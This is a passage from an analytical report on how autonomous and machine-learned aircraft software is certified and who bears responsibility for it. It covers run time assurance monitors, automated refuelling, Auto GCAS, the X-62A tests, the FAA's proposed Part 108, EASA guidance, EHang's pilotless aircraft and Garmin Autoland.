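4. A switch passes the command on if everything is within limits. Otherwise it selects a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function.
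5. The fallback flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, and the complex function may get control back afterwards.

Every part except the complex function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a mistake by the network could destroy the aircraft, engineers must develop the monitor, switch and fallback to the most demanding standard. They can meet it because these parts are deterministic and much simpler than the network.

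The designers must also show that, in every condition in which the network may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation in that condition.

One attraction for a military programme is that engineers could retrain the network after certification with little or no change to the approval. The approval remains valid only if the limits still suit the retrained network, but checking this is easier than checking the network itself.

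Some systems adjust a dangerous command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that looks for the safe command closest to the one the network produced. If *u*₀ is the network's command and *h* is the margin left before a limit, the filter chooses the command *u* that solves:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large but is not allowed to shrink further when it reaches zero. For example, if *h* is the distance to a boundary in feet and α(*h*) is 0.2*h*, an aircraft 50 feet away is allowed to approach at up to 10 feet per second, and one 10 feet away at up to 2. This kind of filter interferes less than a switch and gives smoother flight.

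Either kind has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast for any command to prevent a collision. The limits must therefore exclude both the collision and every state from which the aircraft can't recover.

### Refuelling behind a tanker

Participants in the June 2021 summit applied this design to an uncrewed aircraft taking fuel from a tanker. In the Navy's method, the tanker trails a hose that ends in a drogue, a basket about two feet across with a coupler in the middle. The pilot of the receiving aircraft steers a probe into the coupler, with less than 4 inches of error, and then pushes the hose in about 10 feet to start the fuel flowing. Turbulence and the air pushed ahead of the receiving aircraft move the drogue around. Pilots lose this skill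 without practice and must show recent experience before an ocean crossing.

The summit gave the learned software, a neural network, only the job of locating the drogue in camera images. In the sequence Costello and Adams describe, conventional software first flies the receiver to the pre-contact point, 5 to 20 feet directly behind the drogue, using satellite navigation to measure its position relative to the tanker. The neural network then locates the drogue, and the flight control software steers the probe towards it. After contact, the receiver holds its position by satellite navigation again, takes its fuel, and backs out to the pre-contact point.

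A monitor continuously enforces two boundaries. The first is a keep-out zone around the tanker, which the receiver must never enter. The second is an allowed volume behind the tanker, called the "corridor of autonomy". The receiver may act autonomously only if doing so will keep it inside this corridor.

Costello and Xu work out the corridor for an F/A-18 tanker. The refuelling pod trails 43 feet of hose, and they assume the drogue normally sits 42 feet behind the pod and 5 feet below it. Their corridor is a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet that extends 10 feet forward and 10 feet back from the best refuelling point. The software must ignore anything outside the corridor that looks like a drogue, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.

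Another proposed limit is a cone that starts at the rim of the coupler and widens towards the receiver. A pilot tolerates a larger error 10 feet from the coupler than 5 inches from it, and the cone likewise allows the software less error as the probe gets closer. Flight tests would have to determine the cone's exact dimensions. If the tip of the probe leaves the cone, or the monitor predicts that it will, the receiver must slow down and drop back to the pre-contact point before trying again.

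The prediction matters because a jet can't stop closing at once. With closing speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the receiver moves this much closer before it stops:

distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the receiver closes at 5 feet per second (about 3 knots), takes a second to react, and can then slow by 1 foot per second every second. These made-up figures give a stopping distance of 17.5 feet. A monitor that acted only when the receiver reached the keep-out zone would act 17.5 feet too late. At 3 feet per second, the stopping distance falls to 7.5 feet, so a limit on closing speed would be as useful as a limit on position.

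The refuelling demonstrations of 2006 and 2015 showed that a data link could place a receiver accurately behind a tanker and the probe could make contact. But Costello and Xu explain that such programmes relied on a person to check that the system had identified the drogue correctly and was approaching it safely. Under a permanent clearance with nobody in or on the loop, the software and its monitor would have to make that check without a person, which the demonstrations did not test.

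### What the official would be accepting

With run time assurance, a flight clearance official has to find that the limits are right, the monitor works, its sensors are accurate and the fallback is safe, but no longer has to find that the network will always behave well. An acquisition official then accepts the risk that one of those four findings is wrong.

Limits can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss, and even a perfect monitor would enforce the mistake. Costello and Xu define the refuelling point as about 10 feet ahead of where the probe first meets the drogue. If their corridor ends 10 feet behind the refuelling point, the drogue's normal position is on the corridor's rear edge, and software enforcing the limit might reject a drogue that had drifted back a few inches. They probably meant to centre the corridor on the drogue.

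The monitor is the easiest part to check because engineers already have methods for verifying simple, deterministic software, but its sensors are harder to check. The keep-out zone is a set of coordinates relative to the tanker, so if faulty navigation data put the tanker 15 feet ahead of its true position, the zone would move with it. The receiver could then be close to a collision while the monitor showed a safe distance. Costello and Xu assume that satellite navigation can fix a point relative to the tanker to within 4 inches. They also say engineers must evaluate sensor limitations, hardware failures, emergencies and cyber attacks before the fleet could use such a system.

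The pre-contact point is a good fallback because a receiver can usually wait there safely, but other aircraft need different fallbacks. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone, studied by the German Aerospace Center, with a monitor that would end the flight if the drone crossed a boundary, bringing it down before it reached a populated area. That is acceptable for a drone carrying parcels over empty land, but nobody would accept it for a helicopter with a casualty on board.

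All this could change who signs. Suppose that a decision engine makes a dangerous move once in 500 refuelling attempts, which would be a high risk if nothing stopped it, and that the monitor and fallback fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. The chance of a collision on any one attempt is then:

1/500 × 1/10,000 = 1/5,000,000

The Pentagon's risk matrix rates a catastrophic hazard of that probability as medium, so a programme manager could accept it. But multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the engine and the monitor fail independently. If a navigation fault misleads both once in 100,000 attempts, that fault alone makes a collision about fifty times as likely as the calculation suggests. The matrix then rates the risk as serious, and the decision returns to a more senior official. Anyone asked to accept the risk should look for such shared faults first.

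A monitor also doesn't exempt a programme from the full analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires of software that could cause a catastrophe, whereas ASTM's approach allows the complex function to remain unproven. A naval programme would have to reconcile the two approaches or ask someone to accept the unfinished analysis as a high risk. In addition to a monitor, Costello and Adams recommend evidence about how engineers trained the network. They also recommend human supervision as a further safeguard, although the summit had assumed there would be none.

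### Staying inside the limits and still being wrong

Suppose an uncrewed receiver reaches a tanker over the Pacific with enough fuel for 40 minutes, and the nearest place to land is 30 minutes away. The air is rough and the drogue is swinging. Each attempt takes three minutes and ends with the probe leaving the cone, so the monitor sends the receiver back to the pre-contact point. After three attempts, it has 31 minutes of fuel left. A pilot would leave now. The software starts a fourth attempt, which also fails, and the receiver no longer has enough fuel to reach land. No part of the system has malfunctioned, and the receiver stayed clear of the tanker and retreated safely each time.

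Engineers would presumably add a fuel limit, and they could add others for a leaking hose or a tanker that has to turn. Each new limit covers a problem that somebody foresaw, but a pilot is there partly to handle unforeseen ones. Limits also cannot settle every decision. If two aircraft are short of fuel and the tanker can supply only one, either choice might be within every limit, and someone still has to decide which aircraft gets the fuel.

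Run-time assurance works best where recognising danger is easier than deciding what to do, so it suits refuelling better than landing on unprepared ground. A monitor for refuelling has to measure a distance, which is much simpler than finding a drogue in a picture. A monitor for landing could check the slope and the wind, but it would also have to recognise a wire, or a child at the edge of the field. It would then need much the same perception as the decision engine it was checking, and would be nearly as hard to verify.

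*A Near-Term Path to Assured Aerial Autonomy* (Bartlett, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023) divides autonomous functions into those that engineers can certify under existing standards, those that need run time assurance, and those that need statistical evidence. On an H-60, a run time monitor could keep the helicopter within its power and slope limits, but the choice of landing field would probably still need statistical evidence.

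### A system that takes control from fighter pilots

The best evidence that an automatic safeguard can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles because the software monitors the pilot, who is the complex function. It uses no machine learning.

The software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain heights. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g, and then returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground has caused 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Many of these pilots were disoriented or had fainted under high acceleration. One student with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in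 a turn and came round to find that the aircraft had already begun to recover.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the collision-avoidance system's design priorities in order: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions." Preventing collisions comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or injure the pilot, and because the designers knew that pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably be enough. The system therefore pulls up only after a competent pilot would have done so, and the pilot can override it.

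NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that, at a conference on 2 December, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business announced that Israel's F-16s would receive an American ground collision avoidance system, which she credited with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes how the system saved an F-22 in June 2020, which Lockheed Martin counted separately. The F-16 total was the same in June 2023, so either the system has saved no F-16 since, or the company has not updated its figure.

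These results are impressive because each save very probably prevented a crash. But to work out a failure rate, an official would also need to know how often the system intervened unnecessarily and how many aircraft hit the ground despite having it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the design can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal F-16 crashes, but this figure is not a count from service.

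One known failure occurred on 6 May 2023, when an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power in thick cloud 11 seconds after take-off. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the fault disabled Auto GCAS and corrupted the main display of the aircraft's attitude, the angle at which it is flying. The aircraft reported the loss of Auto GCAS but gave no warning that the attitude display was wrong. The pilot became disoriented, unintentionally descended and ejected at 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries. The crash destroyed the $29 million aircraft.

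The investigators blamed the power loss and the weather, and did not find that Auto GCAS had caused the crash. But one electrical fault both misled the pilot and disabled Auto GCAS, which was meant to protect a misled pilot. This matters to anyone signing for a monitor, because an uncrewed aircraft could suffer both failures at once and would have nobody on board to realise that something was wrong.

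Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a landing monitor would. A fighter in a dive should almost never hit the ground, and pulling up is nearly always right, but a landing helicopter has to touch the ground, and pulling up may send it into wires. For almost all of every flight, Auto GCAS does nothing, and a qualified pilot flies the aircraft and is responsible for it. Its record is good evidence that automation can catch a pilot's rare mistakes, but the refuelling proposal needs a monitor that can catch a network's mistakes, which may be more frequent and stranger.

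### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned software within strict limits on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under experimental control systems. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, quotes the researcher Kerianne Hobbs, who calls these limits a "sandbox". If the software takes the aircraft outside the sandbox, control switches to a human pilot, who has room to recover because the aircraft's true limits are further out.

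Software trained by machine learning first flew the X-62A in December 2022, under a DARPA programme. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board and could switch the software off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft while the software manoeuvred against another F-16, again with a safety pilot on board.

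The flights support one of the main claims for run time assurance, that limits let engineers fly unproven software and change it quickly. They are weaker evidence that limits can replace a pilot, because the fallback was a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a plan for a related test in which a neural network would join formation with another aircraft. The plan put a filter around the network and kept the sandbox around both, but still relied on a safety pilot as the last line of defence.

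The 21 flights are also a small sample. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them, the upper bound on the intervention rate would be about 13 per cent per flight. An official who accepted the risk of flying the same software without a pilot would have to find another fallback and show that it worked as well as an alert test pilot.

### The state of the standards

ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft. The second edition, F3269-21, came out in 2021 and covers aircraft systems more generally. ASTM requires a review of each standard every five years, so F3269-21 is due for review in 2026. Hobbs and Li describe the two editions as the first recommendations for certifying run time assurance, which they consider the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems.

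The standard gives engineers an agreed design but doesn't specify where to set the limits. During the revision, the drafters deliberately left the safety margins and the details of each part to the designer. They also wanted more research on what should happen when several monitors trigger different fallbacks at once, as they might if an aircraft had to avoid both the ground and a tanker. An official reviewing a design that follows F3269 therefore still has to judge whether its limits suit the task.

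Standards for the learned software itself are less settled. The 2021 summit relied on early guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which asks developers to show that their training data are accurate and complete and that the network performs properly on data it hasn't seen. Costello and Adams also advise against letting a network keep learning in service until engineers have confidence in it. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished systems that have finished learning before they fly from systems that continue to learn.

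The European agency widened its guidance in March 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on a standard for developing such systems since 2019. The 2024 guidance covers software that assists people or works in a team with them. It leaves more independent systems, including those that nobody supervises, for later.

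## Who is responsible in civil aviation when there is no pilot?

American civil aviation law makes one person, the pilot in command, directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it (14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then ask for a written explanation.

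A similar rule, 14 CFR 107.19, covers drones under 55 pounds that people fly for work. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command, who has the same direct responsibility and final authority. The remote pilot must be able to direct the drone and must make sure that losing control of it would not endanger people, property or other aircraft. Neither rule provides for a flight that nobody can direct.

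### Moving the duty to the operating organisation

Most professional pilots work for an operating organisation, such as an airline or a delivery company. The organisation decides whether to start, continue or end a flight, a power that the regulations call operational control. It also writes the procedures and trains the crew. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for ASTM's group on autonomy, argues that this organisation should remain accountable when software takes over decisions from its staff. The organisation buys the software, configures it and decides how to use it.

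Blanks and colleagues compare the software to an outside repair shop. An airline may pay another company to overhaul its engines, but it must still ensure that the work meets the airline's approved standards. The comparison holds only if the operating organisation can check the software as well as it can check an engine. They therefore want manufacturers to state the software's limits, partly explain how it reaches decisions, and let the operating organisation adjust it to fit its procedures. A small delivery company would still depend on the manufacturer for almost all its knowledge of the software.

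Procedures would also become harder to change. An airline's chief pilot can tell every crew within hours to avoid a particular approach. If the procedure is part of the software, the manufacturer may first have to write an update, test it and get it approved.

Only the pilot in command may break the rules to deal with an emergency. The operating organisation has no such power, which leaves a gap in the law when there is no pilot. If a drone's battery is failing and the only empty ground within reach is under prohibited airspace, a remote pilot could land there and explain afterwards. An operating organisation that programmed the drone to do the same would be deciding to break a rule before any emergency existed. Blanks and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve such actions in advance, as ordinary procedures. That would work for a foreseeable emergency such as a failing battery,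 but the pilot's emergency power is most valuable when nobody has written a suitable procedure.

### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would move many of a remote pilot's duties to the operating organisation. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), would create Part 108 for drones that fly too far away for anyone on the ground to watch directly. These drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly below 400 feet, but could not carry people.

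Part 108 is not yet in force. President Trump ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that date (DroneXL, 2026). The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July but did not make the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way when Congress's deadline passed on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The duties below come from the 2025 proposal, and the final rule may change them.

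- The operating organisation is responsible for its drones and for the competence of its staff. It must send the FAA flight data every month and report any emergency departure from the rules within ten days.
- The operations supervisor, whom the operating organisation appoints, is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safety and security of all its drone flights.
- Flight coordinators have tactical oversight of drones in the air, and one coordinator may watch several at once. Each needs five hours' supervised experience on the model, but no FAA pilot certificate.
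- The manufacturer tests the drone, declares that it meets industry standards, and specifies how many drones one coordinator may oversee.

The training company Pilot Institute quotes the supervisor's duty from the FAA. The duty's wording is almost the same as in 14 CFR 91.3, but a pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft he or she is flying, whereas the supervisor would be responsible for a fleet. A delivery company with the simpler form of approval could have 100 drones in operation. If each made 30 deliveries a day, the supervisor would be the final authority for 3,000 flights a day and would see almost none of them.

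The supervisor's job is more like a British duty holder's than a pilot's. The supervisor could reasonably answer for the training, the procedures and the decision to keep flying after a near miss, but could not be expected to have judged whether a particular garden was clear. The operating organisation, not the FAA, would decide whether the supervisor was qualified.

A flight coordinator needs only five hours, compared with the 500 that the Navy requires of a helicopter aircraft commander, but the FAA does not expect a coordinator to do a pilot's job. The drone has to keep itself stable in bad weather and after equipment failures, and the coordinator has only simplified controls. The coordinator is therefore "on the loop", supervising the drone rather than flying it. The manufacturer sets the number of drones per person in its manual, which partly determines how much attention each flight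 gets.

### The case for the change

The FAA's argument starts from current practice in the drone industry, which it says increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention, partly because a drone has no responsible person on board who could take control (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). A licence to fly by hand is weak evidence that someone can supervise automated aircraft.

The present system also places a company's duties on an employee. DRONELIFE points out that under Part 107 a waiver for company-wide flying must be in one person's name, which makes that person responsible and potentially liable for it. A remote pilot may have had no part in choosing the drone, the software or the delivery schedule. The company chose them and has the money to improve them.

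Supporters also want to avoid the paperwork. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 separate waivers to keep up its inspections. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that general rules could make such work routine and also help emergency services and farmers. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* quotes Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". He favors general rules because they would give the agency a common standard to enforce.

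### Objections from pilots and a drone company

DroneUp, an American drone company, wants general rules but "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It considers the title "flight coordinator" ambiguous and says the role lacks the training standards and clear accountability of established aviation jobs. If the role stays, DroneUp wants it renamed and its training expanded. The complaint about training is reasonable, but it is less convincing as a case for keeping the pilot, because a licensed pilot with simplified controls and many drones to watch could do little more than a coordinator.

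Pilots' groups have concentrated on right of way. Drones must now give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that was not electronically broadcasting its position would have to give way to a Part 108 drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private aircraft owners and pilots, wants to keep the existing priorities and require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray crops at low altitude, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions would seriously endanger crewed aircraft flying that low.

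This change would give pilots a duty they might be unable to carry out. At 120 knots, an aeroplane covers a quarter of a nautical mile in 7.5 seconds. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of its way, and a small drone might not be visible at half a nautical mile. The operating organisation can fit better sensors, but the FAA proposed to require automatic detection of aircraft that do not broadcast their position only for flights over the densest crowds. Another remedy, which DroneUp recommends, would be to require every crewed aircraft to carry a transmitter, but aircraft owners would have to pay for the equipment.

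The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. If the final rule keeps it, the operating organisation would take over the remote pilot's duties, and a pilot who works for somebody else would take on some of the duty to avoid a collision.

### Compliance instead of a signature

Civil aviation has no counterpart to the military official who signs for a known risk in a particular aircraft. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the FAA generally keeps risk acceptable by requiring a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and compliance with operational requirements. To certify an aircraft, the FAA has to find that its design complies with published standards. No FAA manager can approve a design that doesn't comply on the grounds that the country needs the aircraft.

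The standards set how much risk is acceptable. For an airliner, any failure that would probably kill everyone on board must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. In a fleet that flew ten million hours a year, each such failure would occur about once a century at that rate. For a light aeroplane with a single piston engine, FAA guidance allows a probability of one in a million, a thousand times as high. The FAA therefore accepts risk for a whole class of aircraft when it sets the standard. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) calls this approach a safety continuum, which matches the strength of oversight to the risk to the public.

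Engineers apply those probabilities to hardware. For software, as Costello and Adams explain, they assign a development assurance level according to how bad a failure could be, and the software has to meet the objectives for that level. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most demanding level, including tests of the code and a trace from every part of it back to a written requirement. A military programme that skips some of the equivalent work can ask an official to accept the extra risk, but a civil manufacturer has to finish the work or change the design.

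A civil manufacturer could not sell the imaginary H-60, whose decision engine chose a dangerous spot once in 500 landings, even if someone agreed to accept the risk. It might not be able to certify a much better engine either, because engineers cannot trace the numbers inside a neural network to written requirements. The manufacturer could put a verified monitor around the network, limit the network to advising a pilot, or ask the FAA to write special conditions for a feature that existing standards do not cover.

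The FAA's refusal to make exceptions protects passengers and people on the ground, who cannot judge the software and have not agreed to take part in a mission. It also prevents a manufacturer that is behind schedule from looking for someone sympathetic to sign off. But this protection then depends heavily on who writes the standards. Under Part 108, drones would not need ordinary airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would instead develop and test them to industry consensus standards, according to the FAA. Those standards would need the FAA's acceptance, but companies that sell drones would help decide how safe a drone has to be.

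Nobody signs to accept the residual risk of a compliant civil aircraft. The regulator has accepted it in general terms. The manufacturer is responsible for whether the design meets the standard and for dealing with defects that appear later. The operating organisation is responsible for how it uses the aircraft, and the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. If there is no pilot, one of the other three has to take responsibility for the flight, and only the operating organisation can deal with the flight while it is happening.

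### Exemptions and waivers

The FAA comes closer to accepting a particular risk when it makes an exception to its own rules, because an official has to judge one company's drones, routes and procedures. A company that asks for an exemption must explain why the exemption would be in the public interest, and why it would either not harm safety or provide at least the same level of safety as the rule does. To waive one of the small-drone rules, the FAA must find that the company can fly safely under the waiver's conditions.

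These decisions still differ from military risk acceptance. An assistant secretary of the Navy may knowingly accept a high risk because the mission is worth it, but an FAA official who grants a waiver has to conclude that the flights will be safe, and can't accept a serious danger in exchange for faster parcel delivery.

A waiver also leaves the remote pilot's responsibility unchanged. The FAA can waive the requirement to keep a small drone in sight and the ban on one person flying several at once, but the rules it can waive do not include 14 CFR 107.19, which makes the remote pilot directly responsible. A remote pilot with waivers may therefore have a dozen drones beyond the horizon and remain directly responsible for every one. Part 108 would at least bring the law closer to how a company that flies drones this way works.

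### Europe: allocating the pilot's tasks

European Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as a drone flight in which a person cannot intervene. It also distinguishes the remote pilot from the operator, which can be a company or an individual.

Flights in the open category, which pose the least risk, need a remote pilot who can keep control of the aircraft. The specific category covers riskier flights, and the operating organisation normally has to designate a remote pilot for each one. If the operation is autonomous, the organisation must instead properly allocate the remote pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. For example, one employee might check the weather and another the landing site, while the software monitors for other aircraft.

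For most flights in this category, the operating organisation also has to assess the risk and obtain the national aviation authority's approval. As with an American waiver, the authority must be satisfied that the safety measures are adequate for that operation. This is more flexible than always requiring a pilot, but a list of tasks can leave out things a competent pilot does without being told, such as noticing anything odd.

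The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for artificial intelligence, which depends on how much authority people keep:

- At Level 1, the software assists a person. It might highlight possible landing fields for a helicopter pilot.
- At Level 2, the software and the person work as a team. It might choose a field and begin the approach while the pilot supervises and can take over.
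- At Level 3, the software decides and acts largely by itself. At Level 3A a person can still override it, but at Level 3B nobody does.

EASA's proposed specifications cover only Levels 1 and 2, so a manufacturer that wants to certify a Level 3B engine does not yet have a European standard to comply with.

EASA has distinguished control of an aircraft from command of it. Blanks and colleagues quote its view that "a human is always in command", even if software controls the aircraft. Any drone that carries people belongs in the certified category. The air taxi rules the European Union adopted in 2024 cover aircraft with a pilot on board.

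### China's pilotless passenger aircraft

In October 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China issued a type certificate for the EH216-S, a 16-propeller electric aircraft that carries two passengers and has no pilot or pilot's controls. Its manufacturer, EHang, received a production certificate in April 2024. In March 2025 the regulator certified the first two operators, an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in the city of Hefei, to carry paying passengers on short sightseeing flights.

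The regulator had no standard approval for an aircraft that did not meet the ordinary rules, so it wrote special conditions for an aircraft without a pilot and required EHang to comply with them, much as the FAA might do for a new kind of design. The approval is strong evidence that a civil regulator can certify a passenger aircraft with nobody on board to fly it.

The EH216-S is weaker evidence about judgment because it flies preset routes between prepared sites while staff at a ground command centre monitor the flight. It is mostly automation, with a human on the loop. People chose the landing site and checked it for wires well before the flight, so the aircraft does not have to decide whether an unfamiliar field is safe.

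EHang said that aircraft of this family had made more than 40,000 trial flights by the time of certification. Even if all the flights had been alike and none had ended in an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate would be about one in 13,000 flights. The regulator must therefore have relied heavily on its engineering analysis and on restrictions on where the aircraft could fly.

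The passengers have no authority over the flight and the ground staff have only some, so the operating organisation is responsible for the route, the staff and the decision to fly in a given wind. EHang's operator is a subsidiary of the manufacturer, which makes passengers less likely to face two unrelated companies blaming each other. However, it also means that the people who decide whether to stop flying have a commercial interest in the aircraft's reputation.

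### Garmin Autoland over Colorado

In the United States, the FAA has certified software that can choose an airport and land an aeroplane with people on board. The software, Garmin's Autoland, is for emergencies in small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency.

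On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew there, broadcasting an automated warning of "pilot incapacitation" on the way. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway and kept other aircraft away. Autoland lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines.

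Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the warning was wrong and neither pilot was incapacitated. They were in cloud and ice above mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. They decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over. Townsley said they had acted under the emergency authority in 14 CFR 91.3.

Some of this has independent support. Another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, in a voice that seemed to come through an oxygen mask. The FAA's more limited statement, quoted in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025), confirmed that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that an "onboard emergency autoland system was activated". Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the FAA was investigating,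 but the agency appears to have published no findings. The claim that the crew were monitoring the system and could have taken over still depends on their employer's word.

If that account is right, the pilot remained the pilot in command throughout. Autoland controlled the aircraft and chose the airport, but the pilot had the authority to disconnect it and was responsible for choosing not to. 14 CFR 91.3 does not transfer that responsibility to Garmin when its system engages. If Autoland had headed for a closed runway, the FAA could properly have asked why the pilot let it continue.

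A reader who replied to Ryan's article thought the crew should have intervened. In the reader's unconfirmed reconstruction, Autoland held the aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, although lower ground lay in another direction. A pilot who knew the cabin had lost pressure might have turned that way to descend sooner. The crew may have had good reasons to stay with Autoland, but if the reader is right, Autoland's choice of airport took too little account of the pressure loss.

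Because of the false warning, the controller had to manage the airport as if nobody on board could fly, although there were apparently two conscious pilots. An automated system can report that it has taken control, but it may have no information about why the crew let it.

If both pilots had fainted, one of them would still have been responsible for the flight under 14 CFR 91.3, though neither could have made a decision. Autoland would have been acting with nobody in or on the loop, a use the FAA had approved in advance. The FAA could approve it because the task is unusually well defined. The system chooses among known airports with runways of known length, and can use reported weather. One successful emergency landing adds very little statistical evidence, but a passenger whose only pilot has collapsed has no better alternative, so even an imperfect system is likely to save lives. This argument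 does not justify an operating organisation removing a healthy pilot to save money.

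## Is it fair to hold the supervisor or the signatory responsible?

The most common solution is to keep a person on the loop and hold that person responsible for the flight, which leaves the existing rules almost unchanged. Holding the supervisor responsible is fair only if he or she has a realistic chance of catching the software's mistakes, and experiments on monitoring suggest that the chance is often poor. The official who signed the risk acceptance at least chose to let the software fly, but knew nothing about the particular field where the accident happened.

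### Authority can move while responsibility stays

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticized the usual arrangement at an aviation conference in San Diego in 2026. She said that a person can delegate authority to software and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). The pilot-in-command rule keeps a remote pilot responsible however much of the flying the software does, so the pilot must spot a subtle problem in time and take over at once, often in a situation he or she has rarely practised.

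Captains have always handed the controls to co-pilots and remained responsible. But a captain can ask what the co-pilot intends to do, and a good co-pilot speaks up when unsure. Pritchett's main complaint about current designs is that most cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and request help. When the landing software TALOS misjudged the height of some trees at Quantico, the safety pilot had to notice the mistake, because a wrong height estimate does not in itself trigger a warning.

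She also objects to the claim that aviation needs more autonomy because pilots cause so many accidents. Something technical goes wrong on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and the crew usually deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave out these successes, which far outnumber the failures.

Pritchett wants software that reports what it is doing and why, and requests help as it nears its limits. It would be fairer to blame a supervisor who had that information. But the software would still give no warning of mistakes it failed to detect, and those are the ones the supervisor most needs to be warned about.

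### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a supervisor can be blamed after an accident for a system over which he or she had little control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to absorb the force of a crash and protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers that hosted a session on the idea, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", and that this can happen by accident or by design.

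Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column reposted on its author's blog, applies the term to three accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the command to close had been sent. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had detected more than five seconds earlier but never correctly classified. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

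Each of these people played a part in what happened. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road, and one of the Air France pilots kept pulling the nose up despite repeated stall warnings. Elish's idea is still useful because people can blame them for too much. An investigator who considers only the driver's phone use won't ask why Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months before, or why it expected anyone to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely required intervention.

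### What people miss when they monitor

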